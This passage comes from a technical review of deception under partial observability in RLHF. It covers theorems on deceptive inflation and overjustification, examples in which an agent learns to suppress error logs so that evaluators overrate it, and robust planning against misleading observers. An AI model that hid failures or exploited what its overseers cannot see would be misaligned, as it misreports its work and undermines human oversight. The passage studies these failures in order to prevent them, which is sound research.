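The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the gap between its apparent and true value must be larger. This requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. A higher E⁺ counts as deceptive inflation because J_obs is also higher, and a lower E⁻ counts as overjustification because J is also lower.

The theorem does not apply when training happens to find a truly best policy. Even then, the evaluator may have false beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, the best available action looks better than it is because she confuses it with something more valuable. Perfect values would not make a system honest in that case, so a separate anti-deception objective would still be useful.

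*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on this analysis. It defines a policy's evaluation error as J_obs − J and applies the definition to evaluators who lack the time or capacity to check everything an AI agent did. By the identity above, this error can be zero when large overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so it measures biased training better than it measures how often people are misled.

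### Hiding a failed installation

The paper's main example is an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads the log. It first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. The total becomes 11 if that installation succeeds and −4 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages by adding a short instruction to the command. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones, so a hidden failure lowers the total by a further r points.

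If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent stopped after the drivers or it tried, failed and hid the error. Let p_hide be her credence that it hid an error. The silent log then looks to her as if it is worth

1 − p_hide · (5 + r)

A visible failure looks like −4. Hiding the error therefore looks better whenever p_hide is below 5 / (5 + r).

With r at 1, this threshold is 83 per cent. Suppose the installation works half the time and she thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean either thing. An agent that installs openly gets 3.5 points on average, and she estimates its score correctly. An agent that hides its errors averages 3 points but appears to her to average 4.5. Training selects the second agent, which she overestimates by 1.5 points. The less she minds hidden failures, the more suspicious she has to be to prevent them. With r at 45, a suspicion of just over 10 per cent would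 be enough.

Suspicion can also lead to overjustification. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten. The agent should then stop after the drivers and collect its 1 point, because trying to install CUDA gives −2.5 on average. But if she is 90 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure, she will estimate the average return from stopping at −4.4. Training therefore favours attempting the installation with full logging, because this shows her that the agent hid nothing.

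Standard RLHF chooses wrongly at every level of suspicion when the chance of success is above zero but below a third. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because it produces the same silent log as stopping when the installation fails and a visible success when it works.

The second example reverses the meaning of a silent log. The agent has installed Python and can now try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success earns 5 points and failure loses 1. The default log records only errors, so a successful installation is silent. A verbose setting records successes too, but the evaluator finds the long log annoying, which deducts 1 point. Let p_default be the probability the evaluator assigns to the installation having worked when the log is silent.

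If the installation works half the time, a quiet attempt is best and gains 2 points on average over stopping. But an evaluator with p_default at 0.9 credits the agent with 4.5 points for a silent log, so the agent learns to skip the installation and still get the credit. With p_default at 0.1, it learns to use the verbose setting. The learned behavior switches at 0.3.

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training on simulated evaluators with many combinations of belief and penalty. In the first example the agent's behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted, and in the second the theory was right in all but four settings.

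These tests are tiny, but people make the same kind of mistake. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand appeared to be holding it. More recently, language models trained on feedback have misled people who lacked the time or skill to check the models' answers and code.

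### Training with a correct belief model

The obvious remedy is to give the algorithm the evaluator's actual beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this by replacing the identity matrix with her true belief matrix. They gave the algorithm a simulated evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of state sequences, fitted a reward for each state, and computed the best policy for those rewards. In each setting, all ten runs produced the same policy. In the table, "loss" is how far the agent's average true return falls below the best possible.

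| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with her true beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Hides errors (loss 0.5) | Hides errors (loss 0.5) |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Makes a bad attempt (loss 3.5) | Stops after the drivers (no loss) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Skips NumPy (loss 2) | Installs quietly (no loss) |
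| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Uses the verbose log (loss 0.5) | Installs quietly (no loss) |

Using the true belief matrix restored the best policy in three of four cases. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors, even though the algorithm had an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs.

A successful CUDA installation looks the same to the human observer whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so her feedback on that log reveals only the average value of the two possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she thinks they are equally likely and values both at 11. Her choices would be identical if she valued success with suppressed errors at 13 and success with normal logging at 9. An algorithm that settled on these incorrect values would expect 4 points from hiding errors and 2.5 from installing with normal logging. It would therefore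 hide errors, even if it modeled her beliefs correctly.

The second CUDA case has the same gap in the feedback, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck. So only the two NumPy results show the method working as intended.

### What feedback cannot reveal

Theorem 5.2 describes this gap exactly. Suppose the designers know the evaluator's belief matrix and have unlimited comparisons. A return function G̃ fits all her choices if and only if

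G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to both ker B and im Γ. The first of these, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages out to zero under her beliefs, whatever she observes. The second, im Γ, contains the return functions that could come from giving each state a fixed reward and adding the rewards up. Lang and colleagues call the overlap between the two the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, her choices determine the return function up to a constant.

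In the NumPy example, her other comparisons resolve the ambiguity, even though she still can't tell a quiet success from stopping early. Her comparison of an immediate failure with doing nothing shows that a failure costs 1 point. Her rating of a visible failure after Python then shows what stopping after Python is worth. If p_default is 0.9, a silent log looks 4.5 points better than stopping after Python, so a quiet success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9, or 5 points more than stopping. This works because the same states appear in several sequences, and each state has the same reward wherever it appears.

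Noisy observations can be less of a problem than missing ones. If two sequences always look identical, ker B is nonzero, and only the structure of the rewards can remove the ambiguity. But if the evaluator sees a noisy version of what happened and uses Bayes' rule with a prior that rules nothing out, the designers can recover the whole return function from her choices, even when they don't know what she saw on each occasion. Some kinds of noise can still leave ambiguity, for example when one state produces exactly the average of the observations from two others.

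When feedback is ambiguous, some of the return functions that fit it lead to bad policies. In one of the paper's examples, some of these policies are worse than maximising what looks good to the evaluator. Dragan recommends that systems stay uncertain about the reward instead of settling on a single best guess. This would help with ambiguous feedback, since the system could act cautiously. But Dragan also points out that systematically biased feedback leads even a system that tracks its uncertainty to wrong conclusions. Correcting the bias requires a belief model, which alone does not remove the ambiguity.

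### How accurate must the belief model be?

In practice, designers will know B only approximately. Theorem 5.4 covers this case, provided the ambiguity vanishes under the true belief matrix. If the designers' matrix differs from it by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

The double bars denote the overall size of a return function, and Q is a number that depends on the true belief matrix. The same bound applies to the error in the estimated value of every policy. The policy chosen using the wrong return function can therefore be worse than the best policy by at most twice this bound.

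So small errors in the belief model do lead to small errors in the inferred values, but "small" can be very demanding. Let k be the smallest factor by which the belief matrix shrinks any difference between possible return functions, and suppose it never enlarges one. The formula in the paper's appendix then gives

Q = 12/k⁴ + 1/k²

When k is 1, Q is 13, and guaranteeing an error below 10 per cent requires ρ to be below 0.008. When k is 0.1, some differences in value barely affect what the evaluator reports, Q is about 120,000, and the same guarantee requires ρ to be below one in a million. Nobody could promise that level of accuracy for a model of a person, although this is a worst-case bound and actual errors may be much smaller.

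In the NumPy example, suppose the evaluator's true p_default is 0.1 but the designers think it is 0.2. The designers see that a silent log looks 0.5 points better than stopping, divide by 0.2, and conclude that a quiet success is worth 2.5 points, when it is actually worth 5. A verbose success is visibly worth 4, so the agent learns to use the verbose log. Any estimate above 0.125 has this effect, so an error of three percentage points is enough. If her true p_default is 0.9, no overestimate does harm, since even an estimate of 1 puts a quiet success at 4.5.

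An underestimate makes a quiet success seem too valuable. This does no harm when the installation works half the time, because a quiet attempt is the right choice anyway. If it worked only one time in ten, the agent should stop, but an estimate below about five-ninths of the true figure would make it try. How accurate the estimate must be therefore depends on the direction of the error and on which choices are close in value.

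Designers can also try to change the evaluator's beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) studies what evaluators believe about the abilities of the system they are training. It bounds the error of the final policy by the mismatch between these beliefs and an ideal set. In a study with people, the beliefs significantly affected which behaviour participants preferred, and simple interventions could shift the beliefs. In simulations, assuming that the system would act optimally was often a mistake for evaluators. Training evaluators may thus be easier than modelling them, although they still won't see what the log leaves out.

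### Errors that cost more in one direction

Theorem 5.4 measures only the size of an error, but *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows that the direction can matter more. Milli and Dragan study robots that learn what people want by watching them perform a task. A "literal" person just does the task, while a "pedagogic" person chooses actions that will teach the robot something. The robot can interpret either kind of person as literal or pedagogic.

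Suppose a robot doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person take the pavement. A robot that expects literal behaviour learns only a little, since she might have taken the pavement anyway. A robot that expects teaching concludes that the grass is forbidden, because otherwise she would have walked on it to show that it was allowed. If she was just walking to her destination, the second robot has read too much into her choice.

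Milli and Dragan prove that, in any task where the person and the robot want the same outcome, a teaching person paired with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal person paired with a robot that expects teaching. They first show that a person who adapts her behaviour to teach a literal robot does at least as well with it as a person who doesn't. They then show that a literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person, so replacing it with one that expects teaching cannot help. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the person's extra effort, not only from the robot's caution.

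The test used data from 60 people who moved through grids of coloured tiles, some of which were safe and some of which carried a penalty. In half of the conditions people played normally, and in the other half a learner would see the demonstration and earn the participant a bonus. As predicted, the robot that expected teaching did worst with people who were not teaching. More surprisingly, it was also slightly less accurate than the literal robot with people who were teaching, though the difference was not significant.

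One reason is that people vary. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of the participants who were asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the robot that expected teaching fell to 90 per cent accuracy, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. This doesn't explain the whole result, because the robot that expected teaching was still ahead in the simulation. Real people must have differed from the model in other ways that lowered that robot's accuracy more.

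Giving the robot a better model of people's behaviour didn't help either. The paper shows how this can happen using a dataset of nine observations generated by two possible goals. One model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as the other does. But when a robot uses the models to infer goals from behaviour, the first gives the correct set of goals a probability of 0.125 and the second 0.148. The better predictor is worse at inference because it is more accurate about behaviour that already identifies the goal and less helpful about behaviour that doesn't.

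These models describe how people act, while B describes what they believe. But RLHF with a belief model also infers values from choices, so the warning still applies. A belief model that predicts an evaluator's ratings well on average could still lead to the wrong conclusions about what she wants.

### A model that covers the true one

Lang and Forré look for a weaker requirement than an accurate belief model. Nobody really forms beliefs about entire state sequences, so they start with beliefs about features instead. A feature is anything the evaluator cares about, such as whether a piece of code works. Their model specifies which features each behaviour really has, which features the evaluator thinks it has, and which sets of values she might hold. Her rating is the sum of the features she thinks are present, each multiplied by how much she values it.

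In this model, an evaluator doesn't always have to be right for designers to learn what she values. Suppose she rates blocks of code and never notices security flaws. Her ratings then give no information about how she values flaws, and even a return function that rewards flaws fits her feedback perfectly. Now suppose she gives 5 points to a valid block whose flaw she misses, and 1 point to an equally valid block whose flaw she notices. If the designers know what she believed about each block, they can work out that a flaw is worth −4 points to her. To correct the first rating, they also need some way to detect the flaw she missed.

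Designers won't know the human observer's exact features, so Lang and Forré introduce "covering". A belief model covers the true model if, for every set of values the true model allows, it has a set of values that gives the same return to every behaviour and the same rating to every observation. The two models can use completely different features.

If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, then any values in it that fit the evaluator's feedback give the correct return function, so the designers don't need to find the true model. But a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. The designers therefore need one that is broad enough to cover the true model and narrow enough for the feedback to determine the return function.

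They illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator watches from below, so she can see whether each object is on the left or the right but not how far up it is. She can also see when the hand presses, and she wants it to press while over the button. She doesn't care which way round the scene is, so to her there are only three arrangements: the hand and button are in the same square, in neighbouring squares, or diagonally opposite.

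The designers' model distinguishes all 16 positions of the hand and button, but the human observer does not. Their model still covers hers if it requires positions that are rotations or reflections of each other to have the same reward. If the designers also assume that only pressing the button can earn a reward, her feedback determines the return function completely.

If the designers drop the symmetry requirement, the model still covers hers but introduces ambiguity, because it allows a reward of 1 for pressing in one position and −1 for pressing in its upside-down mirror image. The two positions look the same from below and their rewards cancel out, so no feedback can rule these rewards out. A more general model can therefore be worse, even though it still includes the correct one.

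For real tasks, Lang and Forré propose building covering models from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. They base this hope on research with sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into concepts that people can recognise. This translation is linear, meaning each concept is a weighted sum of internal signals. If a similar translation could recover both the evaluator's concepts and her beliefs about what she sees, a model built on the internal signals would cover hers. The designers could then train it to predict her ratings and use the values it learned to judge what actually happened.

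Nobody has tested this proposal, and Lang and Forré call it preliminary. It also relies on language models to predict what people believe, and whether they can do so is a separate empirical question. Even if coverage holds, a foundation model has very many internal signals, and each one adds another way to fit the same ratings. In the grid example, a known symmetry ruled out the extra fits. Designers would need an equally reliable restriction on human values before they could trust the larger model's inferences.

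## Can a planner guard against the worst case over many possible observers?

A planner that doesn't know how the observer draws conclusions can consider several observer models that might be correct, called an observer set, and look for a plan that is honest under all of them. The mathematics is the same whether the set describes uncertainty about one person or differences among many people.

### The worst-case objective

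Let O be the observer set and B_o(h) the belief that model o predicts after history h. In the robust version of the penalty, the planner looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

R(h) − λ · max D(B_o(h), w₀)

where the maximum runs over every o in O. If λ is so large that only beliefs matter, the planner picks the plan whose largest belief error is smallest. In the robust version of the constraint, every plan must satisfy

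B_o(h)(φ) ≤ ε for every false proposition φ and every o in O

Neither formula needs to know how likely each model is.

In the factory example, a planner that assumed a tagging rate of 50 per cent deceived a technician who expected 95. Suppose the planner instead allows for every rate from 50 to 95 per cent. If the robot leaves a faulty machine untagged, the technician's predicted credence that the machine is sound now ranges from 0.82 to 0.98. The top of this range exceeds the limit of 0.9, so the robot has to tag the machine. The planner only needs to check the technician who expects the highest tagging rate, because a missing tag misleads her most. If the planner could rule out rates above 74 per cent, the robot could leave the machine untagged.

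A designer could also allow for uncertainty by subtracting a fixed margin from the limit, but this makes the test stricter for every plan, while using a set of observer models makes it stricter only where the models disagree. All the models predict that a tag reduces the credence in "sound" to zero, so the uncertainty doesn't count against tagging.

The drawback is that the robot stops the line for every fault, even if the technician would never have been misled. But if she learns over time that the robot tags every fault, she will correctly take a missing tag to mean that the machine is sound.

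### Why averaging can hide deception

Designers who know how common each type of observer is might prefer to average. Suppose 60 per cent of technicians expect the robot to tag half of all faults and 40 per cent expect it to tag 95 per cent. The mean credence after a missing tag is

0.6 · 0.82 + 0.4 · 0.98 = 0.89

This is within the limit, so the robot stays silent and misleads 40 per cent of the technicians. Averaging the tagging rates first doesn't help, because the mean rate of 68 per cent gives a credence of 0.88.

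An average makes sense if the harm from a false belief is proportional to the credence and the designers trust their estimates of the proportion of technicians in each group. But a limit of 0.9 suggests that something changes at that point, for example that technicians stop opening the machine. The number of technicians over the limit is then what matters, and the designers could restrict it directly, for instance to 5 per cent. They would still need to know the proportions, but accurate beliefs in one group could no longer cancel out false beliefs in another.

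If the robot works with only one technician, the 40 per cent is the probability that she is the kind of person it misleads. Her expectations carry over from one machine to the next, so the robot would mislead her either about every fault it left untagged or about none.

### When no plan is honest for everyone

A robust constraint can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose the robot has run out of tags and can only turn on an amber lamp or leave it dark. As before, 70 per cent of machines are sound, and this one is faulty. Observer A thinks amber usually means a machine is running normally, and observer B thinks it is a warning.

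| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Expects amber on a sound machine | 60% | 5% |
| Expects amber on a faulty machine | 10% | 95% |
| Credence in "sound" if the lamp is amber | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Credence in "sound" if the lamp is dark | 0.51 | 0.98 |

An amber lamp puts A over the limit and a dark lamp puts B over it, so neither choice satisfies the constraint for both observers. The penalty form still produces a choice. If only beliefs count, the planner turns on the lamp, because the worst case is 0.93 with the lamp on and 0.98 with it dark. The lit lamp still misleads A, so a designer who uses the penalty has to check how large the remaining error is.

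The limit has to apply to each thing an observer might see, not to an average over them. Suppose the robot chooses at random and turns on the lamp 36 per cent of the time. The expected credence in "sound" is then 0.66 for both observers, well under the limit. But on every occasion the lamp is either amber or dark, and either way one of the two observers would be wrong.

The robot needs a signal that both observers interpret the same way. It could display the words "this machine is faulty" or explain what amber means before using it.

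### Explanations that work under every model

Automated planning researchers have studied how a robot can explain itself when it is unsure what a person already believes. They start from "model reconciliation", which addresses cases where a person finds a robot's plan strange because her picture of the task differs from the robot's. The robot tells her about some of the differences until the plan looks best to her too. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual assumptions: the robot's own model is correct, it has access to an approximation of the person's model, and neither model involves chance.

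*Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, by Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, addresses the case where the robot doesn't know the person's model precisely. It introduces the "conformant explanation", a single explanation that works under every model the person might have.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of a robot searching a damaged building while a human commander supervises from outside. The robot is unsure what she believes about four things: whether each of two paths is open, whether the robot can use its hands, and whether it needs them to clear rubble. This gives 2⁴, or 16, possible models. A conformant explanation with three corrections makes the robot's plan look best in all 16. Preparing a separate explanation for each model wouldn't be enough, because the robot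 doesn't know which one to give, and an explanation that suits one model may fail in another.

The number of possible observer models doubles with each uncertain detail, so 20 details give more than a million. Sreedharan and colleagues avoid checking them all by using two extreme models. In the easiest model, every uncertain detail makes the task easier, and in the hardest, every one makes it harder. A plan that works in the hardest model works in all of them. If it is also the best plan in the easiest model, which allows every plan the other models allow, it is the best plan in all of them.

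A similar shortcut works for tagging faults, where the planner only has to check the technician with the highest expectations. It doesn't work for the lamp, because observer A is the worst case when the lamp is amber and observer B is the worst case when it is dark. A planner with many signals may have to check many observers.

A conformant explanation can be long, so Sreedharan and colleagues also define a softer measure. The robustness of an explanation E is

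R(E) = Σ P(m), summed over the models m in which E works

where P(m) is the probability that m is the person's real model. A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1. Suppose the robot in the damaged building were 90 per cent sure of each of its four guesses about the commander. If the guesses were independent, the probability that all four were right would be only 0.66, so an explanation designed for that one model could fail about a third of the time.

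A planner can apply the same measure to deception. In the factory with two groups of technicians, silence about a fault has a robustness of 0.6. But the measure does not reflect how wrong people are, so a technician with a credence of 0.91 in a falsehood counts the same as one with 0.99. Vasileiou and colleagues use a graded measure instead. They look for explanations that make the person more confident in a true conclusion and conflict as little as possible with what she probably believes.

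An explanation that covers every possible observer model will tell some people what they already know. In the rescue example, the commander already knew that the robot needed its hands to clear rubble. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that redundant information can be annoying and may reduce trust. The robot could instead ask questions first and then give a shorter explanation. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) describes this as a choice between asking possibly many questions and giving a lot of information.

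A conformant explanation always exists, because in the worst case the robot can tell the person about every difference between their models. This works only if she understands and believes each statement. If observers might interpret a statement differently, or some wouldn't believe it, the robot can end up with no honest option, as it did with the lamp.

The explanation only has to make the person agree that the plan is best, so she may still have other false beliefs afterwards. If a question reveals that she already accepts the plan, the robot explains nothing further, even if she accepts it partly because of a mistake. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that this could count as lying by omission. To prevent deception, a planner would have to make sure the explanation leaves her with true beliefs about everything that matters, whichever of the possible models is hers.

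### What economists have proved about uncertain receivers

Economists have studied a similar problem using "Bayesian persuasion", a model that Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A sender decides in advance how her signals will depend on the facts. A receiver who knows this rule sees a signal, updates his beliefs and acts. The sender wants him to do whatever benefits her, such as convict a defendant or buy a product, and doesn't mind whether his beliefs are accurate. Results from this model therefore apply to an anti-deception planner only if they don't depend on the sender's motives.

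The sender's best scheme is often fragile. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a buyer who thinks a third of apples are good, and who gains as much from a good apple as he loses from a bad one. If the seller calls every good apple and 49.9 per cent of the bad ones "probably good", he buys almost two-thirds of the apples. But if he thought only 32 per cent of apples were good, he would buy none under the same scheme. The scheme leaves him barely willing to buy, so a tiny error in the seller's model of him ruins it. An anti-deception constraint can create the same fragility, because the plan with the highest reward may only just satisfy the constraint.

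The remedy is to leave a margin above the threshold. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, consider a prosecutor who thinks the judge's belief could be anywhere within ε of the one Bayes' rule gives. She should aim for the judge's conviction threshold plus ε. In an example from Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts if his belief in guilt is at least 0.5. A prosecutor who assumes the judge follows Bayes' rule can get 60 per cent of defendants convicted. One who allows for an error of 0.05 has to raise the judge's belief to 0.55, which reduces the conviction rate to about 55 per cent.

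The argument depends only on the threshold, so it also supports subtracting a margin from an anti-deception limit.

#### Receivers who are almost Bayesian

The sender's motives matter much more when she decides how much to reveal. Massicot and Langbort (2024), in *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)*, study a sender who knows a fact x, made up of n independent numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. She wants the receiver's estimate to be close to k times x. If k is 1, she wants him to be accurate, and if k is 2, she wants him to think everything is twice as large as it is. A perfect Bayesian would form the estimate x̂ from her message, but this receiver's estimate can be anywhere within ε of x̂. If she plans for the worst, her expected cost is

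(1 − 2k) · E‖x̂‖² + k²n + ε² + 2ε · |1 − k| · E‖x̂‖

Here E denotes an average and ‖x̂‖ is the size of the estimate, which tends to be larger when the message is more informative.

When k is 1, the last term disappears and the first term makes more information better, so full disclosure is best however large ε is. The only loss left is the receiver's own error, ε². When k is 2, the last term penalises information. If x is a single number and the sender must tell everything or nothing, she prefers to tell nothing once ε exceeds about 1.9. A scheme that reveals only large values of x does better still. In their general analysis, Massicot and Langbort find that the sender shares less as the receiver departs further from Bayes' rule, which harms the receiver considerably.

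An unreliable receiver gives a manipulative sender a reason to say less, but not a sender who wants the receiver to be accurate. This assumes that the receiver's error has the same upper limit for every message, but in the lamp example the models disagree by 0.82 after an amber lamp and by 0.47 after a dark one. How closely observers agree about a signal can therefore matter as much as how informative it would be to an ideal observer.

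#### Receivers who choose almost the best action

Chen and Lin allow the receiver to choose any action that is nearly as good for him as the best one, and they give an example where full disclosure fails badly. The example has two equally likely states. The sender gains 1 if the receiver chooses the first action in the first state, and the receiver gains 1 if he chooses the second action in the second state. All other payoffs are zero.

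If the sender reveals the state, the receiver is indifferent between the actions in the first state. The standard theory assumes he then does what she wants, which gives her an average of 0.5. But the second action is never worse for him, so he could always choose it, and she would get nothing. No other way of signalling would help her.

This failure occurs even though the receiver knows exactly which state he is in, so a planner that wanted him to have accurate beliefs would have succeeded completely. Chen and Lin also prove that the sender loses little if each action is the receiver's only best choice in some state and his departures from the best action are small enough.

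The model includes receivers with slightly wrong beliefs. If a receiver's belief is within ε of the correct one in total variation distance, and his payoffs run from 0 to 1, then the action he chooses is at most 2ε worse for him than the best one. But a receiver can also choose the best action while believing something quite false, so a guarantee about observers' actions doesn't ensure that their beliefs are accurate.

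Predicting actions also makes planning harder. Yang and Zhang prove that no algorithm can always find the sender's best worst-case scheme in polynomial time unless P = NP, although they give efficient algorithms for problems with few states or few actions. They also show that a sender who only recommends single actions may get half of what she could get with richer signals. A planner that limits only observers' beliefs avoids this difficulty because it doesn't have to predict what each observer will do.

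#### Receivers who learn from other sources

*Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) studies a sender who doesn't know what else the receiver will learn. In its example, a defendant is innocent with probability 1/2, and guilty of a misdemeanour or a felony with probability 1/4 each. The judge convicts if guilt is at least two-thirds likely. A prosecutor who expects no other evidence would call every guilty defendant guilty, along with half of the innocent ones, which leaves the judge's belief in guilt at exactly two-thirds. But a hostile witness could confirm a felony in a few of these cases. In the others, the judge's belief would fall just below two-thirds and he would acquit.

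Dworczak and Pavan prove that full disclosure always gives the sender the best possible guarantee, though other schemes may match it. The prosecutor gets the same guarantee if she reveals who is innocent but doesn't say which crime the others committed. She also does better this way if no witness appears. Guarding against the worst case therefore makes her reveal innocence, but she can still hide how serious the crime was.

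A sender who wants accurate beliefs has no such reason to withhold information. Suppose her loss is the squared Euclidean distance between the receiver's belief and the truth. With two states, if his belief in one of them is p, her expected loss is 2p(1 − p), which is zero only when he is certain. Dworczak and Pavan show that the sender must reveal which of two states is true if any uncertain belief between them is worse for her than disclosure. Here every uncertain belief is worse, so full disclosure is the only robust solution. Full disclosure is also her best scheme when she knows exactly what the receiver will learn, so guarding against the worst case doesn't change what she reveals.

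This supports a policy of telling people everything, but only if, as the model assumes, disclosure has no drawbacks, the receiver understands each signal correctly, and other sources can only give him more genuine evidence. In the factory, the first assumption fails because a tag stops the line, and the second may fail because people may misunderstand a lamp.

In *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, Kitano and Yanagita (2026) work out which preferences a sender must have if she judges each scheme by the worst information leak that could follow. Their receiver also follows Bayes' rule, and they assume that a sender who provides no information has nothing to leak. The robot in the factory can't choose to provide no information, because a missing tag is itself evidence.

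### The cost of a large observer set

Adding a model to the set can rule out a misleading plan that the other models would allow, but it can also rule out an honest one. If the models' errors are independent and normally distributed, a misleading plan that is over the limit by one standard deviation of a model's error passes one model about 16 per cent of the time and all three of a set of three about 0.4 per cent of the time. An honest plan that is under the limit by the same amount passes one model 84 per cent of the time and all three 60 per cent of the time.

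Adding more observer models doesn't help if they all share the same error. If every modeled observer follows Bayes' rule, or sees the side of the machine with the tag, planning for the worst case among them doesn't protect a real technician who does neither.

Adding one extreme observer to the set as a precaution can also make the robot less honest. Suppose the designers include a technician who is 99 per cent sure that every machine is sound and ignores everything the robot does. The robust constraint then has no solution for a faulty machine. Under the robust penalty, her error is the largest in the set whether or not the robot tags the machine, so tagging doesn't change the penalty. The robot therefore stays silent, because that has the higher task reward, even if every other technician would have understood a tag.

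Dworczak and Pavan propose a rule that would help here. The sender first keeps only the schemes with the best worst-case result, then chooses among them using the model she thinks most likely. If the planner applied this rule to belief errors alone, tagging and silence would tie in the worst case. The planner would then choose tagging, because under the most likely model the observer's credence in "sound" would be 0 after a tag and at least 0.82 after silence.

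The planner could also minimise regret. A plan's regret for an observer is its belief error minus the lowest error any plan could have achieved with that person. The technician who ignores the robot then has no influence on the choice, because every plan has zero regret for her. Silence has a large regret for the other observers, so the robot tags the machine.

Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, show how different the two criteria can be. A job candidate has an even chance of being qualified and influences what a recruiter learns by suggesting referees. A long contract is worth 1 to her and a short one 0.1. She doesn't know whether the recruiter would ever offer a long contract, even to someone who was certainly qualified. If she plans for the worst case, she assumes he wouldn't. To maximise her chance of a short contract, she then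 leaves him only 75 per cent sure that she is qualified, even when what he learns is favourable. If he would have offered a long contract, she loses at least 0.4. With full disclosure, she loses less than 0.1 whatever the recruiter is like.

Gradwohl and colleagues also prove that, under either criterion, tiny uncertainty about the receiver's preferences almost never matters much to the sender. This is less reassuring for an anti-deception planner, because its main uncertainty is about how people interpret what they see, and that uncertainty may be large.

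### When the real observer is outside the set

A robust objective protects the people in the observer set. Sreedharan and colleagues explicitly assume that one of their candidate models is the person's real one. The protection also extends to observers whose beliefs are close to a member's, though the guarantee is slightly weaker. If the objective limits each member's credence in any falsehood to 0.9, an observer whose belief is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of some member's will have a credence of at most 0.95 in any falsehood.

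An observer who is further away may have no protection at all. In the factory, every member of the set knows that sound machines never get red tags. A new technician might come from a plant where a red tag meant that a machine had passed inspection. Suppose she expects tags on 90 per cent of sound machines and 20 per cent of faulty ones. If the robot tags a faulty machine, her credence that it is sound is

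0.7 · 0.9 / (0.7 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.2) = 0.91

The robot has misled her with the one action that was safe for every member of the set.

The designers could add her to the set of possible observers, but the robot would have no acceptable choice, because a tag would mislead her and a missing tag would mislead the technician who expects the robot to tag 95 per cent of faults. Lang and Forré's covering models involve a similar compromise, since a model has to be broad enough to include the truth but narrow enough to be useful.

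The solution is to give the robot a clearer signal or to use evidence about real people to rule out some of the possible observers. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) takes the second approach by planning for the worst case only over prior beliefs consistent with observed behaviour.

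## Can the planner ask people what they believe?

Evidence about real people can rule out some of the observers a planner has to allow for. The most direct way to get it is to ask people what they believe, which researchers call belief elicitation.

Designers can check the robot's behaviour afterwards by asking people what they believe. Suppose the robot leaves a faulty machine untagged, and someone then asks the technician how likely the machine is to be sound. If she says 98 per cent, the robot broke its limit of 90 per cent, whatever its observer model predicted. Designers can also estimate the model's error from the gap between her answer and the prediction.

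The answers can also serve as a training signal. In the penalty form of the objective, designers replace the predicted belief B(h) with the reported belief r, and training then favours behaviour with a high expected value of

R(h) − λ · D(r, w₀)

Nobody has to write down an observer model in this case, although the planner still has to learn how its behaviour affects people's answers.

During a task, answers can narrow the observer set. If the technician's credence that an untagged machine is sound is c, the robot can work out the tagging rate she expects:

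q = 1 − (0.7 / 0.3) · (1/c − 1)

An answer of 0.82 means she expects it to tag half of all faults, and 0.98 means she expects about 95 per cent. In the lamp example, the robot could learn which observer it is dealing with by asking one question about what amber means. But the formula holds only if she follows Bayes' rule and thinks 70 per cent of machines are sound, so the robot still needs an observer model to interpret her answer.

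### Ratings before and after a message

The simplest method is to have people rate a claim, show them a message, and have them rate the claim again. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, did this with 304 American adults. Each participant judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0 to 100 per cent, read a language model's reply, and used the slider again. Participants could not choose 50, so they had to lean one way. The AI's answers on the factual claims were always correct.

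The researchers measured "belief shift", or how many points a person moved toward the AI's position. It averaged about 15 points for facts and 11 for opinions. Replies in a neutral tone moved people by 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for very confident replies and 10.6 for hesitant ones. After people read a correct answer, the share of their factual judgements that were right rose from 63 to 80 per cent, so a fifth were still wrong.

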